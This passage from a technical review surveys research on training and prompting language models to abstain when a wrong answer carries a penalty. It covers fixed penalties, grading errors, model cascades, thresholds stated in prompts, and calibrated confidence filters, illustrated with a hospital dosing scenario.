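| 10 to 5 | 83% to 91% | 88% | 87% |
| 5 to 2 | 67% to 83% | 83% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% to 67% | 90% | 49% |
| 1 to 0 | 0% to 50% | 14% | 39% |

Six of the eight figures are in the ideal range, and a seventh misses it by about one point. The eighth, 90%, is based on only two extra answers per hundred problems. On MedQA, a set of much longer medical questions not used in training, the four figures are 86%, 69%, 48% and 40%, so the cut-offs carried over to the new format. This is good evidence that the penalty moved the cut-off to about the right place on average, but it isn't proof, because separately trained models can also differ in which problems they can solve.

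An average can hide mistakes on individual questions too. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the λ = 10 model was especially cautious. The λ = 0 model solved two of them in 86% and 88% of its attempts, both below the 91% threshold, so always abstaining was right. But the λ = 0 model solved the other three in at least 98% of its attempts, and the λ = 10 model abstained on those in 69% to 78% of its attempts.

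One possible explanation is that the models learned to abstain when their reasoning gets long. In a sample of 44 abstentions on the puzzles, 59% mentioned time or effort, as in "This is taking too long", and 14% described a logical dead end. The reasons a model gives may not be the real cause of its behavior. But if the models did learn to abstain this way, their caution may change when a developer allows longer responses.

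### Very high penalties and grading errors

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, but the highest penalty that left them with a useful model was 10 on puzzles or mathematics and 5 on medical questions. The hospital's λ = 10 is at the edge of the tested range, and the λ = 50 it would need with a short-staffed pharmacy is well outside it.

A stronger model could probably train at higher penalties, but the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer becomes harder to detect as the penalty rises. At λ = 100, the threshold is just over 99%, so a model with a 98% chance of being right should abstain, while one with a 99.5% chance should answer. All eight sampled answers would be right 85% of the time in the first case and 96% of the time in the second, so most groups would look the same in both cases.

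Grading errors are a more basic obstacle. Suppose the grader marks a share e of right answers as wrong. An answer that is certainly right then earns 1 with probability 1 − e and loses λ with probability e, so on average it is worth

(1 − e) − eλ = 1 − e(1 + λ).

At λ = 9 and e = 10%, this is zero, so even a model that is never wrong gains nothing by answering. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right passes the grader with probability p(1 − e), so answering is worthwhile only if

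p > t/(1 − e).

| λ | Intended threshold | Grading error that makes a certain answer worthless | Actual threshold at e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% | none: abstaining is always better |

At high penalties, wrongly accepting incorrect answers shifts the confidence threshold for answering much less than wrongly rejecting correct ones. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and makes no other errors, the actual threshold at λ = 9 is 0.895 instead of 0.90.

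In mathematics, a grader can make this kind of mistake over notation. Mohamadi and colleagues found that some of the MATH answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in details such as which of two commands was used to typeset a fraction. For the four models trained at penalties from 0 to 5, these were about 1.3% of all right answers. That hardly matters at λ = 5. At λ = 100, the same error rate would mean that an answer certain to be right earned about −0.3 points on average, so a model would score best by never answering. However, a model might learn to use the notation that the grader accepts, and the share was only about 0.6% for the model trained at λ = 10.

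Factual questions are harder to grade because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that their exact-match grader had marked, with ChatGPT suggesting a verdict on each and one person checking every verdict. They concluded that 40 responses marked wrong were right, and they didn't overturn any of the 64 marked right. All the clear grading mistakes were therefore of the kind that makes a model too cautious.

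These counts don't give an overall value for e, because the researchers drew fixed numbers from different categories of response instead of sampling at random. Correcting the reviewed labels didn't change their main conclusions. But they trained with thresholds of up to 90%, and at 90% an e of 10% would have removed any reason to answer.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Terven and colleagues tried one in an earlier phase and rejected it after it gave the expected verdict in only 44 of 56 test cases. A developer who can estimate e from a random sample can instead lower the training threshold to t(1 − e). To get an actual threshold of 0.90 with e = 5%, the developer would train at 0.855, or λ = 5.9. This adjustment works only if the grading errors fall evenly across questions. If the grader always rejects the correct answer to a question, the model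 will learn to abstain on it at any penalty above zero.

### Serving several cost regimes with several models

If fixed penalties work only within a limited range, a developer can still train a separate model for each penalty it needs within that range. A quiz might use the model trained at λ = 1, and the hospital the one trained at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues' five medical models took only 138 GPU-hours to train in total, plus 11.5 for a shared first stage. But these models were small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and a developer would have to test and run each model separately.

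The models can also work together in a cascade. The system sends a question to the most cautious model first and, if it abstains, passes the question to the next most cautious one. It returns the first answer it gets. On MATH, adding the models one by one gave these results:

| Models used, by λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Accuracy of the answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
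| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | 96% |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 88% |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 83% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 75% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 32% |

Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model gets 91.1% right, and the full cascade is almost as accurate with about a tenth as many queries. On the logic puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries. The averages are low because the first model answers most questions. A question that only the last model will answer takes five queries, one after another, so the hardest questions take the longest.

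A full cascade also loses most of the caution that the penalties produced. It gets 10% of the MATH problems wrong, compared with 11.4% for the λ = 0 model alone. At λ = 10, it scores about −10 per hundred problems, while the first model alone scores 35. A developer should therefore stop the cascade at the model trained with the user's own penalty. On MATH, this was the best stopping point for λ = 10, 5 and 1, but it scored less than half a point more than using that model alone.

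The cascade's main advantage is that knowing which model gave an answer helps a user judge how reliable it is. The user can expect an answer from the first model to be right about 96% of the time, and one from the last model only about a third of the time.

Asking the same model again can also turn an abstention into an answer, because its responses vary. On the puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each question to the λ = 1 model until it answered, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones rose from about 3% to 7%. The extra right answers outweigh the extra wrong ones at λ = 1, but not at any penalty above about 3.75. A nurse who keeps asking about a dose until the model answers would face the same trade-off at λ = 10, so the hospital's system would have to recognize repeated questions and keep returning "I don't know".

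## Whether one model can follow a penalty stated in the prompt

A hospital with a separate model for each penalty has to switch models when its pharmacy loses staff and λ rises from 10 to 50. If one model could follow a penalty stated in its prompt, the hospital would only have to change the number. It could also state a low penalty for questions about visiting hours and a high one for questions about doses. In the earlier mixed example, using separate penalties was worth five times as much as using a single threshold.

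Students leave blanks when an exam takes off marks for errors, and guess when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can seldom adjust this way, because most tests don't include the scoring rule for wrong answers and blanks. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini because it often abstained instead of guessing. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

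A developer can state the penalty in an existing model's prompt and hope that the model adjusts to it, or train a model on many penalties so that it learns to adjust.

### Stating the penalty to an existing model

Kalai and colleagues added a scoring rule to the SimpleQA questions and gave them to four models at their default settings. The rule offered 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the marks for abstaining, which is equivalent to wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the credit rose.

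The table gives their scores at λ = 1, in points per hundred questions. In the last column, the model also answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and Grok 4 gained 20 points from one added instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted when the rule set no penalty for errors. It got 46% of the questions right instead of 37%, presumably because it guessed where it would otherwise have abstained.

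Although the models had become more cautious, all four still scored below zero at λ = 3 and λ = 9 without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at λ = 3, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9. The check raised their scores at these penalties too. It used only the model's own answers and its own judgment of them, so the models could have detected some of their doubtful answers but didn't when given only the stated rule.

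Mohamadi and colleagues found that models responded much more weakly to a stated penalty. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, on questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt allowed "I don't know", gave the points for each outcome, and told the model to maximize its expected reward. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and a fifth version of the prompt omitted the penalty.

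On the mathematics problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty. On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained even once under any of the five prompts, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At λ = 25, a model that answers everything breaks even only if it gets more than 96% right, so every one of them would have scored higher by staying silent. (Exactly zero abstentions in about 70,000 responses is a surprising result. A fault in the program that read the answers could also produce it, though the paper gives no sign of one.)

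On the science questions, by contrast, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100. The rate for DeepSeek's V3 model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

Some models concluded that they should abstain but answered anyway. In one mathematics problem with λ = 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the problem omitted the size of one person's raise and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then considered what it would say if forced to choose, and gave a wrong figure.

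### Why the two tests differ

Part of the difference comes from the questions. A model that gets 95% of grade-school problems right has little reason to abstain at λ = 1 or λ = 5, where the thresholds are 50% and 83%, so its low abstention rate there isn't a failure. The four models in the SimpleQA test got only 37% to 71% right when the prompt didn't state the rule, so they had far more doubtful answers to withhold. In the test by Mohamadi and colleagues, the clearest response also came on the hardest set, where accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%.

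The highest penalty is also hard to interpret, since at λ = 100 a grader that marks 1% of right answers wrong brings even a perfect model's score down to about zero. But this can't explain the medical results, where some models got more than a third of the questions wrong and still never abstained.

Whether a prompt states a penalty for errors or a credit for blanks may not matter much. Kalai and colleagues tried penalties instead of credits in a small trial and got similar results, even though the model has to work out its confidence threshold from a penalty. If an error loses 25 points, for example, the model must work out that it needs 96% confidence to answer, while an offer of 75% credit for a blank makes the threshold almost explicit.

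Terven and colleagues put the threshold itself in the prompt, telling Qwen3-14B to answer only if its probability of being correct was above the stated number. On 200 short factual trivia questions, like those in SimpleQA, the model answered 78% at a threshold of 0.60 and 75% at a threshold of 0.95. Only about 56% of its answers were right in either case. Because the prompt stated the threshold, the model had no arithmetic to do. So short factual questions and a clear instruction are not enough to make a model respond strongly to a change in the threshold.

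The remaining difference is in the models tested. Those in the SimpleQA test were mostly newer than the 11 that Mohamadi and colleagues used, and Terven and colleagues tested a fairly small model with its extended reasoning turned off. Newer and larger models may be better at following a stated penalty, but this is only a guess, because neither of the two larger studies gave the same questions and wording to both sets of models. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond differently.

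### Training one model on several penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to follow the stated penalty. They used the same Qwen3.5-4B model and MATH problems as in their fixed-penalty experiments. For each problem, they drew the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stated it in the prompt, and used it in the reward.

The penalty-conditioned model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between λ = 0 and λ = 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Another model, trained with a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the penalty-conditioned model.

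Their explanation starts from the objective that training maximizes, which is the average over all the penalties of

(share right) − λ × (share wrong).

Suppose the model ignores the number in the prompt. Its shares of right and wrong answers are then the same at every penalty, so the average becomes

(share right) − 3.6 × (share wrong).

This is exactly the objective for a fixed penalty of 3.6. A model can therefore earn a good reward by learning one moderate level of caution. It can earn more only by also learning to vary that caution with the stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models learn the simple solution first, citing earlier research in which neural networks learned simple rules before using their full capacity. If a model ignores the stated penalty, changes in the penalty only add noise to its rewards.

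The fixed-penalty results show that adapting to the stated penalty could have raised the model's score only slightly. Scored at all five penalties with equal weight, the model trained at λ = 2 averages 65.4 points per hundred problems, while using the matching model at each penalty averages 68.2. A single model that ignored the stated penalty could therefore score within 3 points of one that matched all five fixed-penalty models. Most of that gap comes from λ = 10, which appeared in only a fifth of the training problems. It isn't surprising that training on this dataset didn't teach the model to use the penalty. Adapting might have raised the score more on a harder set of problems with more doubtful answers.

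### Random thresholds with no upper limit

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar method, which they call explicit risk thresholding, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated t and the resulting penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model accordingly. They tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, at intervals over 60 training steps.

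The model's rates of abstention and error hardly depended on the threshold t. It made fewer errors as training went on, but its ratio of right answers to wrong ones didn't improve at higher thresholds. It also abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They think the random thresholds made the learning problem too noisy, and they moved on to methods in which the model states its confidence.

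The choice of scale may have made things worse. According to the paper, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), which is the standard scale used here. With t spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is infinite. If the range stops at 0.99, the average is about 3.7, rising to about 5.9 at 0.999 and 8.2 at 0.9999. One problem in a hundred has a penalty above 99, and one in a thousand has a penalty above 999.

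By the argument from the average penalty, a model that ignored t would therefore do best by always abstaining. That fits the excessive abstention at t = 0, though it can't be the whole story, because the training algorithm rescaled the rewards before using them. (For their later methods, Wu and colleagues did switch to a scale on which no reward exceeds 1 in size.)

### A test with a fixed-cost control

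A model might become more cautious at high stated thresholds without having learned anything from the changing rewards, because "Answer only if you are 90% sure" is an ordinary English instruction. Terven and colleagues designed a comparison that can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, or arms, on 504 trivia questions. Each question appeared three times, with eight sampled responses each time, and the prompts stated thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

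In arms A and B, each question appeared three times with the same threshold. Arm A compared responses in groups of four instead of eight. In arm C, each question appeared once with each threshold. Arm D used the same prompts as C, but its reward always used a threshold of 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. If rewarding the model according to the stated threshold teaches it something, C should beat D.

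The table gives results on 2,000 new trivia questions, averaged over three training runs and two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85. On the scale Terven and colleagues used, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, where t is the threshold.

| Arm | Thresholds stated for each question | Threshold in the reward | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Points per 100 questions |
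|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 79.4% | 57.1% | −14.1 |
| A | One | As stated | 27.5% | 71.3% | −0.9 |
| B | One | As stated | 31.0% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| C | All three | As stated | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.9 |
| D | All three | Always 0.75 | 46.3% | 69.0% | −2.7 |

Arm C scored 3.6 points per hundred questions higher than arm D, but the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to +8.4. C scored higher in two of the three training runs and lower in the third. Showing each question with all three thresholds instead of one (C against B) had a smaller effect, about 1 point, and its direction also varied between runs.

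Even if C's advantage is real, it doesn't seem to come from following the stated threshold. When that threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, C answered 2.0 percentage points fewer questions, and D, whose reward ignored the threshold, answered 2.2 points fewer. C scored higher because it was more cautious at both thresholds, which a fixed penalty could also have achieved.

### How training can lose the penalty

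He and colleagues claim that their method, RLEC, is the first to make this kind of training work. They argue that the earlier failures don't show that one model can't follow many thresholds, and that explicit risk thresholding failed because the algorithm discarded most of the information about t.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues used, GRPO, divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. As described earlier, this erases the penalty in a group with only two kinds of outcome, and a group with only one kind gives no signal. The penalty can affect the update only through groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare from the start and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of eight, which doubles the compute needed to generate them, didn't fix the problem.

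Their first change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty affects the update. But a wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses 9 points, so questions with high thresholds can outweigh the rest and make training unstable.

The second change controls this by multiplying all three rewards by (1 − t) raised to a power b, which leaves the best decision unchanged. The rewards for a right and a wrong answer become:

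| Threshold t | λ | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.95 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 and −9 | 0.32 and −2.85 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

Setting b = 0 gives the rewards used in explicit risk thresholding. Setting b = 1 gives those of Terven and colleagues, in which a right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold.

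He and colleagues first tried fixed values of b. At b = 0, the model learned to treat thresholds differently fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply from step to step. At b = 0.5, clear differences between thresholds appeared only after about 400 steps. At b = 1, the abstention curves for different thresholds almost coincided throughout. The third change is therefore a schedule that raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal early and stable updates later. When they kept the schedule but restored division by the standard deviation, the curves coincided again, which is good evidence for the first part of their diagnosis.

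### What the method achieved

They trained Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with paragraphs to read, but in their version one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer may be missing. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was at least a given threshold. The threshold was 0 for one question in ten and was drawn evenly from 0 to 0.9 for the rest.

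As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a binary reward, with explicit risk thresholding, and with the fixed λ = 1 of Wei and colleagues. The behavior of all three barely changed with the threshold.

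They also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' RLCR, in which the model states its confidence and a separate rule withholds the answer if the confidence is below t. In the table, each benchmark counts equally. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the stated threshold, and the score uses Terven and colleagues' scale.

| Model and method | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Points per 100 questions |
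|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, binary reward | 47.1% | 15.1 points | 7.2 |
| 4 billion, stated confidence and rule | 46.4% | 15.6 points | 17.3 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 46.6% | 11.4 points | 15.3 |
| 30 billion, binary reward | 52.3% | 13.0 points | 8.8 |
| 30 billion, stated confidence and rule | 52.1% | 9.2 points | 14.6 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 52.4% | 8.3 points | 18.8 |

So the model kept nearly all its ability to answer, unlike the one Wu and colleagues trained. At the larger size, it also beat the stated-confidence method on both shortfall and score. At the smaller size, it came closer to the stated thresholds than that method did but earned fewer points.

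These totals are a poor measure of whether a model follows its threshold, and the 30-point rise in abstention is better evidence. The 4-billion-parameter version with b fixed at 1 couldn't distinguish the thresholds, yet its shortfall was slightly smaller than the full method's (10.9 points against 11.4) and its score was almost as high (13.6 against 15.3). As on MATH, a model can get most of the available points by applying one sensible level of caution at every threshold.

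He and colleagues also tested much finer steps on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, raising the threshold by 0.01 at a time and sampling over a thousand responses to each problem. Abstention rose steadily, and wrong answers decreased much faster than right ones. The accuracy of the answers generally met the stated threshold.

### Facts from memory

The method did badly on questions that require remembering obscure facts. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 13 points per hundred questions on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 1.5 on AA-Omniscience, so it would have scored higher on both by never answering.

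The SimpleQA result is worse than the score suggests. The average shortfall was 37 points, which implies that only about 9% of the answers the model gave were right, averaged over the thresholds above zero. When it had to answer every question, it got 8% right. Its losses were less than half those of a model trained with a binary reward, so it did abstain more, but it was almost unable to pick out the questions it could answer correctly.

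The training data may be responsible. The model was trained on mathematics, where it could check its reasoning, and on HotpotQA, where it could see that a paragraph was missing. It was never trained to judge whether it remembered a fact correctly. Answering a nurse's question about a maximum dose without a drug reference is closer to SimpleQA than to either training task. Giving the model the relevant page of a drug reference would make the task closer to HotpotQA, where the average shortfall was only about 1 point.

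### Which earlier failures it explains

The four training experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Divides by standard deviation | Rewards (right, abstain, wrong) | Highest λ | Training steps | Rise in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | 1, 0, −λ | No limit | 60 | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | No | 1, 0, −λ | 10 | 150 | 8 points from λ = 0 to 10 |
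| Terven and colleagues, arm C | No | 1 − t, 0, −t | 9 | 252, much smaller | 2 points from t = 0.65 to 0.85 |
| He and colleagues, 4 billion | No | From the first scale to the second | 9 | About 590 | 30 points from t = 0.1 to 0.9 |

The diagnosis fits explicit risk thresholding best. He and colleagues repeated that method with their own data and got the same flat curves. Restoring the division alone made their own method fail.

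It partly fits arm C. Terven and colleagues had already dropped the division, but they used the scale with b = 1, which also failed for He and colleagues. Terven and colleagues also sampled only about 12,000 responses per training run, compared with about 1.2 million for He and colleagues, so their training might have failed on any scale.

The division doesn't explain the result of Mohamadi and colleagues. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm without the division, and their rewards correspond to b = 0, which did separate the thresholds in the later experiments. Both groups also used the same number of questions per step and responses per question. A more likely explanation is that Mohamadi and colleagues stopped training after 150 steps, about a quarter as many as in the later experiments. They also used problems that their model mostly solved, while He and colleagues included many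 questions that the model couldn't answer from the paragraphs it had. Training the earlier model for longer, or on harder problems, would test both possibilities.

The new result also needs repeating, because He and colleagues trained each version only once, to save computing time. Terven and colleagues trained each version three times and found that the better one changed from run to run.

### High penalties and real stakes

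He and colleagues drew their thresholds from a range they chose for training and did not base on the cost of errors in any domain. Only about one training question in ten had a threshold above 0.8, which is equivalent to a penalty above 4. The hospital's λ of 10 corresponds to a threshold of 0.91, just outside the training range, and its λ of 50 to a threshold of 0.98.

The only test beyond the training range was on the AIME problems, and it went up to 0.95, or λ = 19. Abstention and accuracy continued their earlier trends there. That is encouraging for the hospital's normal penalty, but the penalty for a short-staffed pharmacy is still untested. Extending the training range wouldn't be a simple fix, because grading errors matter more as the penalty rises.

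The wording of the stakes could also matter. He and colleagues used the same sentence in training and testing, changing only the number. A model that learned to respond to "at least 0.9 confident" may not respond to "a wrong answer loses 9 points", and is even less likely to respond to "a wrong dose could injure a patient". For now, the hospital's software would have to convert each penalty into a threshold and put it in the sentence the model was trained on. The software should also stop users from changing the number, because a nurse in a hurry could otherwise set the threshold to zero and get a guess.

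A hospital also shouldn't assume that a model will reach the accuracy stated in the prompt. When He and colleagues asked their smaller model for 90% accuracy, they got about 81%. The hospital could instead test the model on its own dosing questions at many stated thresholds, score the results using its real penalty, and choose the threshold that scores best. The hospital would then be tuning the threshold as it might tune a training penalty, but without having to train another model. On questions like those in SimpleQA, where the model's confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right, the best threshold might be one at which it never answers.

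## Whether one confidence estimate can serve every penalty

A hospital can also leave the penalty out of both the training and the prompt, and rely on a filter. The model, or a separate checker, estimates the probability that an answer is right, and the hospital's software shows the answer only if the estimate is above t. If λ changes, the hospital changes t in the software and leaves the model as it is. Elkan recommended this approach for classifiers.

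This splits the work along sensible lines, since developers can check a probability against results, and pharmacists know what a wrong dose costs.

The drawback of filtering answers by confidence after training is that the filter can only withhold them. A model trained with a heavy penalty might learn to check its working or to answer differently, which a filter can't make it do. The confidence estimate also has to be accurate around the threshold each deployment uses, which for a hospital is near the top of the scale.

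### One reward for every threshold

Rewarding a model for an accurate probability amounts to training it for all thresholds at once. On Terven and colleagues' scale, abstaining earns 0 and answering earns c − t, where t is the threshold and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model states a confidence q and the software shows the answer whenever q is above t. The answer then appears at every threshold from 0 up to q and stays hidden at the rest. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 means adding up c − t from 0 to q, which gives

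cq − q²/2.

Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, so the same quantity is

c/2 − (c − q)²/2.

The first term rewards correct answers. The second subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which averaged over many answers is called the Brier score. A model's average reward over all thresholds is therefore its accuracy minus its Brier score, apart from a factor of two.

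An answer with probability p of being right scores pq − q²/2 on average when the model states confidence q, and this is highest at q = p. If p is 0.8, stating 80% scores 0.32, stating 95% scores 0.309 and stating 60% scores 0.30. The loss from a misstatement is (p − q)²/2. Stating 95% instead of 80% changes the decision only at thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95, where the software shows an answer it should have hidden.

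The accuracy term is needed too, because if the reward used only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, that answer earns nothing, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p²/2 on average.

### Weighting the thresholds that matter

A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events are weighted averages over simple decisions with different costs, and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) used this to fit scoring rules to particular ranges of costs. The squared-error rule gives every confidence threshold the same weight, so half of the weight falls on penalties below 1, only a tenth on penalties above 9, and a hundredth on penalties above 99.

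Wu and colleagues tried weighting all thresholds evenly and weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which favors both ends of the scale. The second weighting produces a logarithmic score, which depends on log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the confidence estimate. If thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.99, this weighting gives 26% of the weight to those above 0.9, compared with 9% under even weighting.

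The squared-error rule and the logarithmic score differ greatly at high confidence. The squared-error rule penalizes the mistake of stating 99.5% when the truth is 98% as much as that of stating 51.5% when the truth is 50%, because both are off by 1.5 percentage points. The logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake almost 30 times as much as the second.

A hospital that knows its penalty lies between 10 and 50 could go further and put all the weight on thresholds from 0.91 to 0.98. An answer stated above 98% confidence would then earn 0.055 on average if right and lose 0.945 if wrong. But an answer stated below 91% would earn nothing whether right or wrong, so training would give the model no reason to get hard questions right, and it could end up stating low confidence on every question. Wu and colleagues note that the rule strictly rewards honesty only if every threshold has some weight.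 The hospital would do better to favor its own range and leave a little weight on the rest.

### Models that state their own confidence

Damani and colleagues' RLCR (ICLR 2026) rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. This reward is twice the average derived above. Wu and colleagues first tried putting random thresholds in the prompt, and arrived at the same reward after that method failed. Averaging over the thresholds removes a source of noise, because it scores each response at every threshold instead of at one drawn at random.

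Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The experiment also included a method that needs no stated confidence. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the critic's prediction at the end of the response can serve as the probability that it is correct.

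In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows what each model would score at λ = 1 if it answered only when its confidence was at least 50%.

| Model | Right when it must answer | Ranking score | Calibration error | Points per 100 at λ = 1 |
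|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | −37.1 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | −25.1 |
| Stated confidence, even weights | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 17.7 |
| Stated confidence, extremes favored | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 13.5 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 39.8 |

Training for confidence did not reduce accuracy, and it turned a large loss into a gain. The small model also ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 ranked its own, but GPT-5 still scored more than twice as much because it solved far more problems. For the even weighting and the critic, answers that passed a threshold were nearly always at least as accurate as it required.

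The critic's result is the best argument in this experiment for keeping error penalties out of training. Its model was trained only for accuracy, without a penalty or being asked for its confidence, and the probability was a by-product of that training.

The evidence on weighting is less clear. On two easier sets of competition problems, the version that favored the extremes improved the ratio of right to wrong answers the most, while the evenly weighted version ranked answers better (0.95 against about 0.90). But Wu and colleagues trained the two versions with different algorithms, so the weights may not explain these differences.

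They then gave the mathematics-trained models factual questions from SimpleQA. The version with even weights got 5.8% right, and its ranking score was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. But its calibration error was 0.46, which suggests that its confidence averaged about 50%. At λ = 1, it would lose about 40 points per hundred questions, and the critic would lose 73.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, and they compare the model's error on SimpleQA with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31). Gemini's error is so large that matching it is weak evidence of good calibration. The model's ability to rank answers by likelihood partly transferred, but its confidence in them was far too high.

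A model can also state its confidence in each claim separately. Software could then apply different penalties to a dose and the ward's telephone number in the same response. Wu and colleagues had no labels for individual steps, so they trained on the final answer and combined the step confidences into one number. Multiplying the confidences worked badly for single steps, because ten steps at an overconfident 80% still give a plausible 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to mark its weakest step. When GPT-5 judged each step, that version's ranking score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but its confidence in single steps was still off by about 26 points.

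### A separate checker and a new set of questions

Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. Qwen3-14B gave four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, producing 8,000 labeled examples. The researchers trained the selector to reply "True" or "False" and used the difference between its scores for those two words as its confidence. They then used 500 other questions to convert that difference into a probability.

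The selector was trained on questions from TriviaQA. Its training did not include NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. It was compared with an untrained version of the same idea, in which the original model judges its own answers. The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Filter | TriviaQA: answered / wrong among answers | Points per 100 | NQ-Open: answered / wrong among answers | Points per 100 |
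|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's raw score | 71.0% / 35.7% | −7.5 | 50.7% / 70.4% | −22.9 |
| The same score, converted to a probability | 20.2% / 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% / 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% / 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% / 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Never answer | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered about 50% more questions than the converted score did, with a much lower error rate. Its 1.8-point advantage (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6) held in all three training runs. Fitting a simple formula that could only rescale the original score to the same 8,000 labels brought no gain, so the selector must have learned something new about which answers to trust.

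Most of the extra coverage came at the higher threshold. At 0.85, the converted score released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21%, of which 11% were wrong. The selector also scored higher than any of the four versions that Terven and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, the best of which earned 0.9 points. Each selector run took about 40 minutes, and each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours.

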